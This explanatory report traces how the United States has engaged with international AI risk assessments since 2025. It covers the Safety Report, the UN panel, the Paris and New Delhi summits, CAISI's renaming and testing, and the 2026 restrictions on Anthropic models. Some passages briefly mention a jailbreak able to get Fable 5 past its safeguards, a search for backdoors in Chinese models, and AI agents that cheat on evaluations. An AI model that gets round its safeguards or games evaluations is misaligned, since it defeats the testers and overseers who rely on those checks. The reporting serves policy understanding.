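# The United States and international AI risk assessment since 2025

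## What are the joint AI risk assessments, and how did the United States support them before 2025?

A joint AI risk assessment is a report on what is known about the capabilities of AI systems and the harm they may cause. Experts from many countries write it for shared use by governments. Two groups now produce such reports. One writes the International AI Safety Report, a review of research on the most capable AI systems that grew out of a summit in Britain in November 2023. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist in Montreal and Turing Award winner, chairs the report, and its two full editions came out in January 2025 and February 2026. The other group is the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the UN panel), made up of 40 experts whom the UN General Assembly appointed in February 2026.

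Under President Joe Biden, the United States helped launch the Safety Report and put a government official on its advisory panel. Donald Trump took office on 20 January 2025. His administration has declined to back the 2026 edition and voted against appointing the members of the UN panel, but in September 2026 it announced talks with China about AI's risks.

Those talks are one reason the assessments matter. Before two rivals can agree on how to handle, say, AI systems that can break into computer networks, they must agree that such systems exist and roughly how good they are. In the UK government's press release on the 2025 edition, Bengio offered the report as "a common basis for policymakers around the world". A shared baseline requires more than a common text, because rival governments must each accept the findings and know that the other accepts them. If Beijing privately believes a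 finding and Washington cannot tell, Washington has little to build an agreement on. Governments can hint at acceptance by backing an assessment, which means formally associating themselves with it, for example by naming a representative to its advisory panel. Backing is public, but it is weak evidence of acceptance because it does not commit a government to every finding.

### How the International AI Safety Report is made

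The British government held its AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. On the first day, the UK government (2023) announced that twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union had agreed on a declaration. On the second day, according to the UK government's *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023), the countries present agreed to support an independent international report on "frontier" AI, meaning the most advanced models. Britain commissioned Bengio to chair it. He and his colleagues were to summarise existing research, without producing new material, and to make no policy or regulatory recommendations.

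The UK government published working rules on 1 February 2024 in *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024). They give nearly all the power to the chair, Bengio, who decides the scope, picks the writers and has the final say on the wording. Each country present at Bletchley nominates one member of an Expert Advisory Panel, which meets at least twice per report and comments on drafts. The chair and the secretariat seek consensus on the panel. If they fail, the chair decides, and members who still disagree can have their views noted in a footnote or an appendix. In a press release that day, *International expertise to drive International AI Safety Report*, the UK government cited the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN body that reviews climate science, as an inspiration for the principles.

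The second edition's process had more stages. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe a writing team of more than 30 people. Outside specialists read the early chapters, and then the advisory panel, a group of senior researchers, and reviewers from companies and civil society read a consolidated draft. The writers incorporated comments "where appropriate". Government nominees gave only technical feedback. Staff at Britain's AI Security Institute and at Mila, Bengio's institute in Quebec, run the secretariat.

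No government can veto the report, and in return none has to take responsibility for it. A disclaimer near the front of Bengio (2025), *International AI Safety Report*, states that the text does not represent the views of the chair, any individual contributor or any supporting government. The UK government's *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) goes further and claims that there was "no industry or government influence over the content". That is a little too strong, because governments chose the people who advised on the drafts, and Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft were among the reviewers. Governments and companies could have had ordinary editorial influence, but not control.

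Backing is therefore a fairly light commitment. The nominees for the 2025 edition were a mixed group. Canada sent its chief science advisor, Japan a Sony executive, China a professor from its Academy of Sciences and the United States an official from the Department of Commerce. Members comment on drafts, and the British secretariat also expects them to "share and promote the findings of the report in their own countries", according to the membership list in the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* notice. A government that names nobody has no nominee to comment on drafts or to spread the findings at home.

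The most likely reason for the ban on recommendations is that the countries' AI policies might differ. They had acknowledged this the day before in *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government. Its agenda lists building a shared scientific understanding of the risks separately from building each country's own policies, and it recognises that the countries' approaches "may differ based on national circumstances". A government that wants to license AI models and one that wants to leave them unregulated can both use a summary of the evidence, but they could not both sign a recommendation.

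Bengio's team stayed neutral on policy, but they chose to identify risks and evaluate ways of reducing them, and said openly that they did not aim to give a full account of AI's benefits. An official who thinks the main danger is losing a technological race, or regulating too early, may find this focus slanted even if each chapter is fair.

### How the UN panel differs

The UN panel came out of a negotiation between governments, and its members cover a wider subject. UN member states promised to create it in the Global Digital Compact of September 2024, an agreement on digital policy. The General Assembly set out the details in *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (UN General Assembly, 2025), a resolution it adopted without a vote on 26 August 2025.

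Its 40 members serve for three years "in their personal capacity", so a Brazilian member does not speak for Brazil. This is a real difference from the advisory panel of the Safety Report, where governments nominate the advisers and the chair appoints the writers. At the UN the experts are themselves the authors, and governments as a body appoint them. The Secretary-General issues an open call, draws up a list of 40 names and submits it to the General Assembly. No more than two members may share a nationality or an employer, UN staff may not serve, and candidates must disclose their conflicts of interest. The first call drew more than 2,600 candidates, according to Guterres, in *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members*; two UN agencies and the UN's digital office reviewed them. (When the Assembly came to approve the list, the Trump administration objected to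 "the nontransparent way" of choosing it, as Inquirer Plus reported.)

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI must give the Assembly one summary report a year, which must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". It can also write briefs on particular themes. The reports cover opportunities and impacts as well as risks, but they exclude military AI, a large omission for anyone interested in relations between great powers. According to its website, the panel held its first in-person meeting in Madrid in April 2026 and plans to launch a preliminary report on 1 July.

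The most important difference is that the panel's report goes to a scheduled international meeting, while Bengio hands his to governments to use as they like. The same resolution created that meeting, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which brings together governments and other interested parties each year for up to two days, in Geneva in 2026 and in New York in 2027. The panel's co-chairs, one from a developed and one from a developing country, present its findings there. Delegates then discuss subjects such as safety, human rights, human oversight and how different national approaches can work together. After the second meeting, the Dialogue's co-chairs are to hold consultations among governments on "common understandings on priority areas" for international AI governance. None of this amounts to binding law, but the resolution lays out in advance a short path from the evidence to a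 negotiation.

The 2026 International AI Safety Report covers only "emerging risks", those at the frontier of AI capability, partly to complement the UN panel's work. It leaves out bias, environmental damage, privacy and copyright, all of which had chapters in the 2025 edition.

### Assessing risks, making rules and signing declarations

Arguments about these bodies often conflate activities that a government can take up or refuse separately. Assessing the risk that a chatbot could help an amateur make a biological weapon, for example, means collecting the tests and judging how much they prove. Bengio and colleagues do this, without obliging anyone to act, when they report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because testing could not rule out that the models might meaningfully help novices.

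Rules, unlike assessments, are binding. For example, Biden's executive order on AI, signed on 30 October 2023, required the Commerce Department to survey American developers about how they build and secure advanced models. Khan (2023) described that task to a House committee in *Statement of Saif Khan*. An assessment may persuade a legislature to write such rules, or persuade it that they are unnecessary.

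A declaration is a political text in which governments announce what they value or intend. The Bletchley Declaration created no legal duties, so a government could sign it and regulate nothing. A government can also refuse to sign a declaration because it dislikes a phrase about inclusion or global governance, and still read the scientific evidence carefully. A refusal to sign is therefore poor evidence of what officials believe about the risks. Support for an assessment is somewhat better evidence, because an assessment is about the research itself, but a government may also withhold support for reasons unrelated to the findings.

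### The American position up to 20 January 2025

On 1 November 2023, while Vice President Kamala Harris was in Britain for the summit, the Biden administration announced a US AI Safety Institute within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement and standards agency. According to the White House's *Vice President Harris Announces New U.S. Initiatives* (2023), the institute was to evaluate dangerous capabilities and share information with similar institutes abroad. Its evaluations would include "red-teaming", in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo promised the summit a formal partnership with the British institute, according to Rappler's *US to launch AI safety institute*. Six weeks later, Khan told Congress that the department intended the institute to remain the hub of the government's AI safety research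 and testing.

On 21 March 2024, the UN General Assembly adopted resolution 78/265, a US-sponsored text on safe, secure and trustworthy AI. The resolution did not set up an assessment body, but the General Assembly listed it among the precedents when it founded the UN panel seventeen months later. The Global Digital Compact, which promised such a panel, also dates from Biden's term.

The international network of safety institutes began as a plan that Raimondo announced in May 2024, as the next summit opened in Seoul. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *U.S. Secretary of Commerce Gina Raimondo Releases Strategic Vision on AI Safety* lists the institutes of Britain, Japan, Canada and Singapore and the European AI Office as existing partners. The department also promised a meeting in the San Francisco area later that year. Raimondo wanted the network partly so that the rules for AI would come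 from "societies that uphold human rights, safety, and trust".

China was not among those partners. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) records that a smaller group of governments at Bletchley, including the United States but not China, planned to work together on testing frontier models and to share the results. Biden's officials tested models with allies, where the exchange could touch on sensitive details. They joined China only in the wider work of reviewing published research, so their support for a joint assessment did not depend on trust between the two countries. Similarly, Khan's testimony to Congress defended both the safety institute and export controls on advanced chips, which were aimed chiefly at China.

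Khan was also the American nominee to the Safety Report's advisory panel. IFP's *Saif Khan*, a biography on the website of the think tank where he now works, describes him as Raimondo's principal adviser on AI policy. *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024), the interim edition published in May 2024, already lists him alongside Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Both governments therefore had someone on the panel, but this does not establish that either government accepted any particular finding, so it is not enough to show a shared baseline.

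The full report came out on 29 January 2025, nine days after Trump's inauguration, and Khan's name was still in it. American backing for this first edition was entirely Biden's decision, which Trump's officials inherited. Khan had been nominated at least eight months before publication, and the writers had stopped work on 5 December 2024. Bengio added only a chair's note on newer models in the weeks before the report came out.

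The United States was still listed when the UK government updated its list of panel members on 4 July 2025, but its entry had changed from Khan to Abby Warren, a deputy general counsel at the Commerce Department. The list does not say when she was nominated or which official nominated her. Seven months later, the 2026 edition did not include the United States in its list of nominating countries.

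## What did the United States refuse in Paris, and what did it do at the next summit?

The Trump administration changed domestic AI policy before the Paris summit. On 20 January 2025, his first day in office, Trump revoked Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which had instructed the Commerce Department to survey developers of advanced models. Three days later he signed a replacement that directed officials to review what agencies had done under Biden's order, undo whatever conflicted with the new policy, and write an AI Action Plan within 180 days. The law firm Mintz (2025), partly quoting the order, described the plan's focus as enhancing "America's global AI dominance". Both orders dealt with rules and priorities and did not dispute any finding about what AI systems can do.

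The United States and Britain declined to sign the declaration of the AI Action Summit, which France and India co-chaired in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. The summit was the third in the series that began at Bletchley.

### What the Paris declaration asked for

The AI Action Summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) has six numbered paragraphs and requires little of its signatories. They affirm six priorities: wider access to AI; AI that is open, ethical, safe and trustworthy, among other things; innovation without market concentration; good effects on jobs; environmental sustainability; and more coordination in international governance. Otherwise they mostly "recognize", "note" and "underline". The statement includes a few concrete projects, such as a platform for public-interest AI with nine founding countries and an observatory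 on AI's energy use. A footnote limits the text to civil uses of AI.

The Council of the European Union's *End of written procedure* (2025) shows that by the evening of 6 February, four days before the summit opened, all the member states had approved endorsing the statement.

About 60 countries signed, including China, India, Japan and Canada. The French presidency's list has 58 states but includes Estonia twice. According to TRT World's *US puts Europe, China on notice over excessive AI regulation*, the presidency also had to remove Montenegro and a duplicate entry for Sweden. The UN, the OECD and a few private organisations also signed.

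The declaration contains little about safety. One paragraph commends the Bletchley and Seoul summits, notes the voluntary commitments launched there, and promises more work on transparency and on risks to "information integrity". The declaration doesn't mention biological weapons, cyberattacks or losing control of AI systems. Nor does it mention the International AI Safety Report, published thirteen days earlier. The only joint assessment in the text is the UN panel, which did not exist yet. The signatories reaffirmed the promise they had made in the Global Digital Compact to create it.

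Someone very worried about AI could therefore have thought the declaration was not worth signing. TRT World reported that Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, called the summit a "missed opportunity" to, among other things, prepare for safety threats from AI.

The United States did not explain at the time why it refused to sign the declaration, according to Pineau, Kar-Gupta and MacAskill, who covered the summit for a news agency. The most direct evidence is a second-hand account from an official of a signatory country who was present for the talks on the text. The official said that language around multilateralism had put the Americans off. This account deserves only moderate weight because the official is unnamed and the source, Unique Tokens' *US and UK refuse to sign summit declaration on AI*, is a repost of a press report. It does fit the declaration, which lists international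 coordination as a priority and supports two new UN bodies.

The Trump administration could also have disliked other passages in the AI Action Summit text. The text ties AI to the UN's development goals and calls for a global reflection that includes gender equality and linguistic diversity. Its promise to address risks to information integrity resembles the European rules on misinformation that Vice President JD Vance attacked in his speech. But Vance might have agreed with one of its priorities, avoiding market concentration.

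### Vance's argument

*JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (Vance, 2025) is the best primary source on American thinking at the summit, although the speech never mentions the declaration. Vance opened by telling the delegates that his subject was "AI opportunity", and noted that safety had been the theme of the summit in Britain.

He argued that America leads in AI because it left developers free to experiment, and that heavy regulation now could therefore kill the industry "just as it's taking off". As evidence of the lead, he cited an estimate that the world would spend about $700 billion on AI in 2028, more than half of it in the United States. He also argued that the EU's Digital Services Act burdens American firms with rules on taking down content, and that the EU's privacy law, the GDPR, is so expensive to comply with that some smaller firms block European users. These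 examples show that regulation can burden companies, but not that the burdens outweigh the benefits, or that a rule on testing the most advanced models, for example, would work like a privacy law that covers almost every business.

Vance then said that those who ask for regulation are very often firms that already dominate the market, and that when such a firm requests safety rules, governments should ask whether the rules would benefit the public or the firm. This suspicion is reasonable, since a large company can afford lawyers and compliance staff that a start-up can't. But a company can profit from a rule that the public also needs, so a government can't judge the rule by the company's motive alone. To answer Vance's question, it needs an estimate of the danger that doesn't come from the company. A joint assessment can provide one, and is more useful to a government that distrusts AI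 companies. Someone who shares Vance's suspicion might object that the Safety Report's reviewers included people from those companies, but Vance didn't make that argument or mention the report.

His complaint about censorship concerned the values built into AI products. He recalled image generators that had depicted George Washington as black, and promised that American systems would be free of "ideological bias" and would never restrict citizens' free speech. This complaint is about who decides what a chatbot may say, and has little to do with whether it could help someone build a weapon.

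Vance himself described risks from AI when he spoke about authoritarian regimes. He told the summit that some had stolen AI and used it to strengthen their militaries and surveillance, and that the United States would stop adversaries from getting capabilities "that threaten all of our people". He didn't name China, but he mentioned subsidised CCTV cameras and 5G equipment, and warned that countries that partner with such regimes chain themselves to "an authoritarian master". So he accepted that advanced AI could be dangerous, but he attributed the danger to the people who have it rather than to the technology. At the end he compared AI to the Marquis de Lafayette's sword, which he had held the day before, saying that it was dangerous in the wrong hands but a tool for liberty in the right ones.

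That picture leaves out accidents and unintended behavior by AI systems. It also presents China mainly as the source of the risk, which fits poorly with a baseline shared with Beijing.

Vance was dismissive of safety concerns but didn't reject them. He said the future would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety", but added near the end that safety concerns do not all "go out the window, but focus matters". Taken literally, this makes safety a lower priority. He came closest to contradicting researchers when he spoke about jobs, declaring without offering evidence that AI "will never replace human beings".

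Gregory Allen, who runs AI work at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, agreed that overregulation was a real concern. But he told NPR's Shivaram (2025) that dropping safety and security altogether could let China take the lead on them. If Allen is right, Vance's policy would weaken US influence over China, the rival Vance was warning about.

### Britain also refused, for other reasons

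The British government, which had hosted the first summit and commissioned the Safety Report, also declined to sign the declaration. Five months later, a member of the House of Lords asked why. The Minister for Gambling and Heritage replied in writing that Britain agreed with much of the declaration but found that it lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not do enough on the harder questions about national security (Twycross, 2025). Her answer repeated almost word for word what a government spokesperson had told the BBC during the summit. Britain did sign the summit's agreements on sustainability and cybersecurity.

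On this account, Britain wanted more discussion of one kind of risk, while Vance wanted less discussion of risk in general. The Law Gazette said the two refusals were "apparently for contrary reasons".

The British account is open to doubt. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, found it "difficult to pinpoint" what the government disagreed with, according to the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*. UKAI, a trade body for British AI businesses, cautiously welcomed the refusal, partly because it kept open the chance to work closely with the Americans. A person close to the government suggested to the press that the wording was "too restrictive", which is hard to reconcile with the complaint that it was too vague. Downing Street insisted that "this isn't about the US", and the prime minister's spokesperson claimed not to know Washington's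 reasons, as the Irish Examiner's *US and UK refuse to sign Paris summit declaration on 'inclusive' AI* reported. Still, it seems plausible that a wish to stay on good terms with Trump played some part.

Even on that cynical reading, Britain kept working on risk assessment after refusing the Paris text, and did more than almost any other government to produce a joint assessment. Its AI Security Institute continued to help run the secretariat of the Safety Report, and the next edition came out on schedule a year later.

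The American case is less clear, but the United States did not withdraw from the Safety Report when it refused in Paris either. In July 2025, five months after the summit, Britain's list of advisory panel members still included an official from the US Commerce Department. The United States was missing from the 2026 list for reasons that are unclear, but its absence did not follow automatically from the refusal in Paris.

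### New Delhi

India hosted the next summit, the AI Impact Summit, in February 2026, shortly after the second Safety Report came out. Michael Kratsios, the White House technology adviser, led the American delegation. On 20 February, before the leaders' declaration appeared, he gave a speech that was blunter than Vance's. "We totally reject global governance of AI," he said, according to the AFP report that Mint published as *'US totally rejects global AI governance'*. He complained that too many international forums, such as the UN's Global Dialogue, keep up "a general atmosphere of fear".

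India's technology minister hoped that more than 80 countries would endorse the declaration. Common Dreams' *Bucking 'Huge Consensus' at India Summit, Trump Admin Opposes Global AI Guardrails* (2026) predicted that the United States "apparently will not be one of them".

The United States and China had both endorsed the New Delhi Declaration when it came out on Saturday, a day late (Fortune, *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*, 2026). MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, lists Britain, the EU, Iran and Russia among the other signatories. The Indian state broadcaster put the total at 88 countries and international organisations (News On AIR, *India-AI Impact Summit concludes with adoption of New Delhi Declaration*, 2026). A month later, an Indian government magazine put it at 91 (New India Samachar, *The world adopted the New Delhi AI Declaration*, 2026).

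The endorsement committed the United States to very little because the New Delhi declaration is not binding. CADE's *AI Impact Summit in New Delhi adopts declaration* (2026) describes its principles as voluntary. The Paris text wasn't binding either, so this can't be why the United States endorsed the New Delhi declaration after refusing the Paris one.

The main headings of the Paris and New Delhi texts differ more on governance than on safety. New Delhi's declaration has seven "pillars", which MeriTalk lists: wider access to AI resources, growth that benefits society, security and trust, scientific research, social empowerment, skills, and efficient and resilient systems. The Paris text called for AI that was "safe, secure and trustworthy". Safety has no pillar of its own in New Delhi, but "secure and trusted AI" covers some of the same ground, and a pillar's title may not reflect everything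 in the text beneath it. Coordination in international governance was one of six priorities in Paris, and none of the New Delhi pillars is about governance. This roughly fits the unnamed official's account of the Paris talks, which suggests that the Americans would sign a declaration without the multilateral language.

The two summits also differed in other ways, so comparing them can't prove the point. The United States may have wanted to please India, or it may have decided that the summits now reflected its view. Kratsios hinted at the second explanation when he said the discussion had evolved, "as this summit itself attests", and noted that "impact" had replaced "safety" in the meeting's name.

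Kratsios's speech makes it hard to read the endorsement as a softer line on risk. According to Mint, he argued that a focus on "safety and speculative risks" holds back competition, entrenches incumbents and shuts developing countries out of the AI economy. Vance had made the point about incumbents in Paris a year earlier, but he had not called the risks speculative. By using that word, which implies that the evidence is weak, Kratsios came closer than Vance to discounting the assessments. How far he discounted them depends on which risks he meant. The "risk-focused obsessions" he named were climate and equity, and neither is among the dangers from advanced models that the 2026 Safety Report covers.

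The endorsement did not change American policy on governance. In June 2026 Jacob Helberg, an under secretary of state, again rejected a global framework for AI, as IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026) reported. He presented an American alternative, the Declaration on AI Opportunity, and urged governments not to approach AI "primarily through the lens of restriction".

### What a signature reveals

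The refusals in Paris were poor evidence of what either government believed about the risks. So was the American endorsement in New Delhi, which came within weeks of a Safety Report that Washington had not backed. A signature shows that officials found the wording acceptable and thought signing would serve them better than staying out. The New Delhi text was general enough for Washington, Beijing, Moscow and Tehran all to endorse.

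For the same reason, endorsing the New Delhi text brought China and the United States hardly any closer to a shared baseline. Each knows that the other approves of secure and trusted AI, but not whether the other believes that current models can break into a power company's network, or what it would count as proof. A signature would reveal more if the declaration stated a finding of that kind, because a government would have to accept the finding publicly or explain its objection.

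## What changed when the AI Safety Institute lost the word "safety"?

The AI Safety Institute, part of the US standards agency NIST, was responsible for testing whether new AI models had dangerous capabilities, such as being able to break into a power company's network. On 3 June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that he would turn it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The center kept testing models for these capabilities and signed up more companies in 2026. But Lutnick left cooperation with allied institutes off its list of tasks, and by November 2026 the center had stopped publishing its research, according to the Associated Press.

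### What Lutnick kept, dropped and added

Lutnick gave the center six tasks in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025). The table compares them with what officials had said the old institute would do. Some of those earlier aims come from the White House's 2023 announcement. Elizabeth Kelly, the institute's first director, described others in March 2024, according to Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute*.

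| Task | AI Safety Institute | CAISI from June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Testing for dangerous capabilities | Yes | Yes, naming cyber, biological and chemical risks |
| Voluntary agreements with developers | Yes, with OpenAI and Anthropic | Yes |
| Guidance | On reducing the risks of models | On measuring and improving security |
| Watermarks that identify AI-made content | Yes | Not listed |
| Cooperation with allies | Yes | Not listed |
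| Evaluating adversaries' AI systems | Not among its announced aims | Yes, including a search for backdoors |
| Opposing "burdensome" foreign regulation | Not among its announced aims | Yes |

Lutnick also told the center to develop tests with other parts of the government, among them the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies.

Testing for national security risks survived almost intact. CAISI is to run unclassified evaluations focused on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". The International AI Safety Report, written by Bengio's team, reviews some of the same risks, so the administration was paying for evidence on some of the questions a joint assessment covers.

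The word "demonstrable" could still narrow the work. Read strictly, it excludes dangers for which the evidence is indirect, such as an AI system escaping its developers' control. Kratsios made a similar distinction in New Delhi when he complained about "speculative risks". But "such as" leaves the list open, and the center's research blog has since covered AI agents that cheat on evaluations, which developers don't intend.

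In his announcement, Lutnick used the word "safety" only in the institute's old name and wrote about security instead. Security usually means protection against an attacker, while safety also covers accidents. But a name is a poor guide to what testers do. The British institute made the same swap when it became the AI Security Institute, and it has continued to test models and publish its findings.

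Lutnick justified the change by claiming that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". The charge is odd, because the institute tested models by voluntary agreement with their developers. He also promised that these standards would no longer limit innovators and that AI systems would remain "secure to our national security standards". Carvao (2025), in an opinion piece the next day, called this language "somewhat contradictory". MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, presented the change as a continuation of the institute's core mission under a new name. That is a fair description of the testing but fits the international work much less well, because the center's only listed task abroad is to defend American interests against foreign regulators and secure "US dominance of international AI standards".

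About a year later, NIST also dropped "Safety" from the name of a consortium of companies and universities that advises it on measuring AI. FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* reports that the group had reached about 280 members, but that NIST had published so little about it that outsiders could not tell what it had been doing. Like the renamed institute, the consortium still covers at least some safety topics, with new working groups that include one on risks and impacts and another on chemical and biological security.

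CAISI's name changed again in autumn 2026, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. Trump had ordered federal agencies in September to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" in official communications, as ExecutiveGov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office* reported. This time only the vocabulary changed. The center's web page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, repeats Lutnick's six tasks almost word for word, with "SI" in place of "AI". Guidance to the Marine Corps on the same order defines SI as the technologies that federal law already calls AI, according to The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon Renames CDAO the Super Intelligence Office*.

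### American tests of Chinese models

Two of the tasks Lutnick gave the center concern other countries' AI. One is to compare American systems with those of adversaries and follow the adoption of foreign systems. The other is to check adversaries' models for security flaws, "malign foreign influence" and backdoors, which are hidden features that let someone misuse a system later.

According to NIST, the center has since evaluated several leading models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. In 2026 it assessed GLM-5.2, which another Chinese company, Z.ai, had released on 16 June. GLM-5.2 is an open-weight model, meaning Z.ai published the numbers that determine how it behaves, so anyone with enough computing power can download and run it. American testers can therefore attack the model for as long as they like and see everything it produces, without permission from Z.ai or the Chinese government.

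These evaluations are one country's assessment of a rival and differ from a joint assessment mainly in who chooses the questions. Lutnick wanted the center to find vulnerabilities in American systems as well, but he told it to look for backdoors and malign influence only in adversaries' systems. The same staff are supposed to help American technology dominate world standards. Their measurements may still be accurate, but a Chinese official has an obvious reason to suspect them of picking tests that Chinese models do badly on.

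The center can best answer that suspicion by publishing its questions and scoring method, so that a laboratory in London or Beijing can run the same test on the same open-weight model and compare the results. Otherwise, readers have to decide how far they trust the Commerce Department. If other laboratories reproduced a finding, it could enter a shared baseline even though it began as one government's study of its rival.

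### More companies, fewer published results

In early May 2026 the center reached agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI to examine their models. Its 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic were continuing on updated terms, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026), so it now had agreements with at least five major developers. NIST said the new agreements would allow evaluations before a model's release and more targeted research, according to ABC Color's *EE.UU. acuerda con Google, Microsoft y xAI revisar sus modelos de IA* (2026).

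Axios called this a sharp change for a White House that had put rapid innovation first. ABC Color traced it partly to Anthropic's Mythos, a model so good at finding serious flaws in software that the company gave it only to selected organisations. The newspaper also noted that David Sacks, Trump's chief adviser on AI, had left in March and that the White House chief of staff and the Treasury secretary had taken over much of his role. Both explanations are plausible. If Mythos was the main cause, seeing what a model could do influenced the administration more than years of warnings had.

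The center receives only $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British institute's budget, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News. The Greek outlet reporter.gr's *ΗΠΑ* put the British budget at roughly £66 million a year, which is consistent with that ratio. The United States spends this much less even though OpenAI, Anthropic and Google develop their models there. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the center more money and support.

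The leadership has been unstable too. In April 2026 the administration hired a director and dismissed them within days. Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?* reports that the replacement, Chris Fall, resigned after three months and that the Commerce Department gave no reason. Arvind Raman, who heads NIST, became acting director and still held both posts in November.

Meanwhile the White House took more control. On 12 October 2026 The Information reported that three senior officials would move from the center to the White House and answer to Kratsios and to Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed the report, in which a White House official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department. In November two former officials told the Associated Press that the center's staff had been asked to report informally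 to a White House office. All these sources are anonymous, but their accounts support each other.

Critics of the move fear that officials close to the president could soften or suppress findings that embarrass the technology industry. Others think proximity to Trump could bring the center attention and funding. Both could happen, because the center could gain influence inside the government while becoming less informative to everyone else.

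There are already signs of the latter. In June 2026 an executive order gave some of the center's work to a new group, and Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* reported that the center would probably keep evaluating models internally but might not be free to publish. In August members of Congress began asking why its public reports had stopped. The center's website, however, lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, a model that came out in mid-June. Either the center stopped publishing after that assessment, or it has been more willing to publish about Chinese models than about American ones.

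Secret evaluations can still protect Americans, for instance by showing a federal agency what to fix in its software before a model's release. Secrecy may also be the only responsible choice when attackers would learn a new method from a published report. But Bengio's team can't cite a result it has never seen, and Britain and China can't respond to it.

### Testing with Britain

On 2 April 2024 the British and American institutes agreed to test advanced models jointly and to share research, model access and staff, according to the AI Security Institute. They later jointly tested at least one model before its release. Lutnick's June 2025 announcement did not end the agreement, but it did not mention it or the international network of institutes that his predecessor, Gina Raimondo, had started. The center could take part in the network under its task of representing American interests, but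 Lutnick described those interests as resisting regulation and leading on standards, and did not mention shared testing.

British testers had their own voluntary arrangements with American companies, so they did not depend only on Washington. These arrangements continued to work for at least a year after the renaming. On 16 June 2026 a minister told the House of Lords that the institute was one of a handful of organisations to have had access to Anthropic's newest models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, before their release. An American order issued four days earlier had already stopped anyone in Britain from using either model. Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reproduces the Lords debate.

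#### The suspension of June 2026

On 12 June 2026, days after Claude Fable 5 came out, Anthropic announced that the US government had ordered it to cut off every foreign national from Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, including foreigners living in the United States and the company's own foreign employees. The order came from the Commerce Department. Anthropic turned both models off for all customers and left its other models running. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* described the order as the first known use of American export controls against a particular frontier model. The United States had for years applied such controls to the chips and tools that power AI.

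Officials were worried about a "jailbreak", a way of getting a model to ignore its safeguards. Mythos 5 and Fable 5 are the same underlying model, but Anthropic gave Fable 5 extra safeguards so that it could be offered to the public. Anthropic understood that the government believed someone could get past those safeguards and use Fable 5 to find weaknesses in software. LBC's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US government orders limiting foreign access* reported the company's objection that it had received only "verbal evidence of a potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak". Anthropic said this did not justify recalling a product with hundreds of millions of users.

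According to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic meeting with White House to resolve Mythos and Fable AI restrictions*, Sacks defended the administration by arguing that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem when asked, so officials acted "reluctantly". He also accused the company of putting its consumer product ahead of safety. An administration whose vice president had mocked "hand-wringing about safety" was now restricting a model on safety grounds, over the objections of a company known for its warnings about AI.

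The public evidence doesn't settle who was right. One member of the Lords claimed that British testers had found ways around the safeguards before the launch, but the minister who replied confirmed only that they had tested the models. Anthropic and the government had also clashed earlier that year. The company had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the government had put it on a supply chain blacklist. That dispute may have made officials less patient, but it doesn't show that the jailbreak was harmless. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* reports that the administration restored access after weeks of negotiations.

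The order was so broad that it covered British government scientists as well as hostile hackers. If officials had believed the model was dangerous, they would have had a reason to want more expert testers, including foreign ones.

#### The request of September 2026 and its reversal

Anthropic released the next version, Mythos 5.1, on 1 September 2026 and gave it only to organisations in the United States. According to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, this was the first time the British institute had missed pre-release testing of an Anthropic model. Henry de Zoete, the institute's director, told a parliamentary committee that no organisation outside the United States had access. He added that his staff had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release.

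Later that month Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the British institute until American officials had examined them. Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* reported that a British official had confirmed the request to Bloomberg. Unlike the legal order in June, this was a request, but a company that had just lost its best products for weeks would have thought carefully before refusing.

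Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* quotes a senior American official who gave two reasons. The government wanted to secure American systems before partners received the models, and the developers were American companies, so "this has been our policy with every new frontier model". The first reason makes sense for a model that can find unknown flaws in software, because each additional organisation with access could leak the model or its discoveries. Britain would lose little from a delay of a few days, but if the delay lasted until after release, its testers could not warn anyone in advance. British testers had examined both Mythos 5 and Astra before release, so either American testers had finished first in those cases or the policy was newer than the official suggested.

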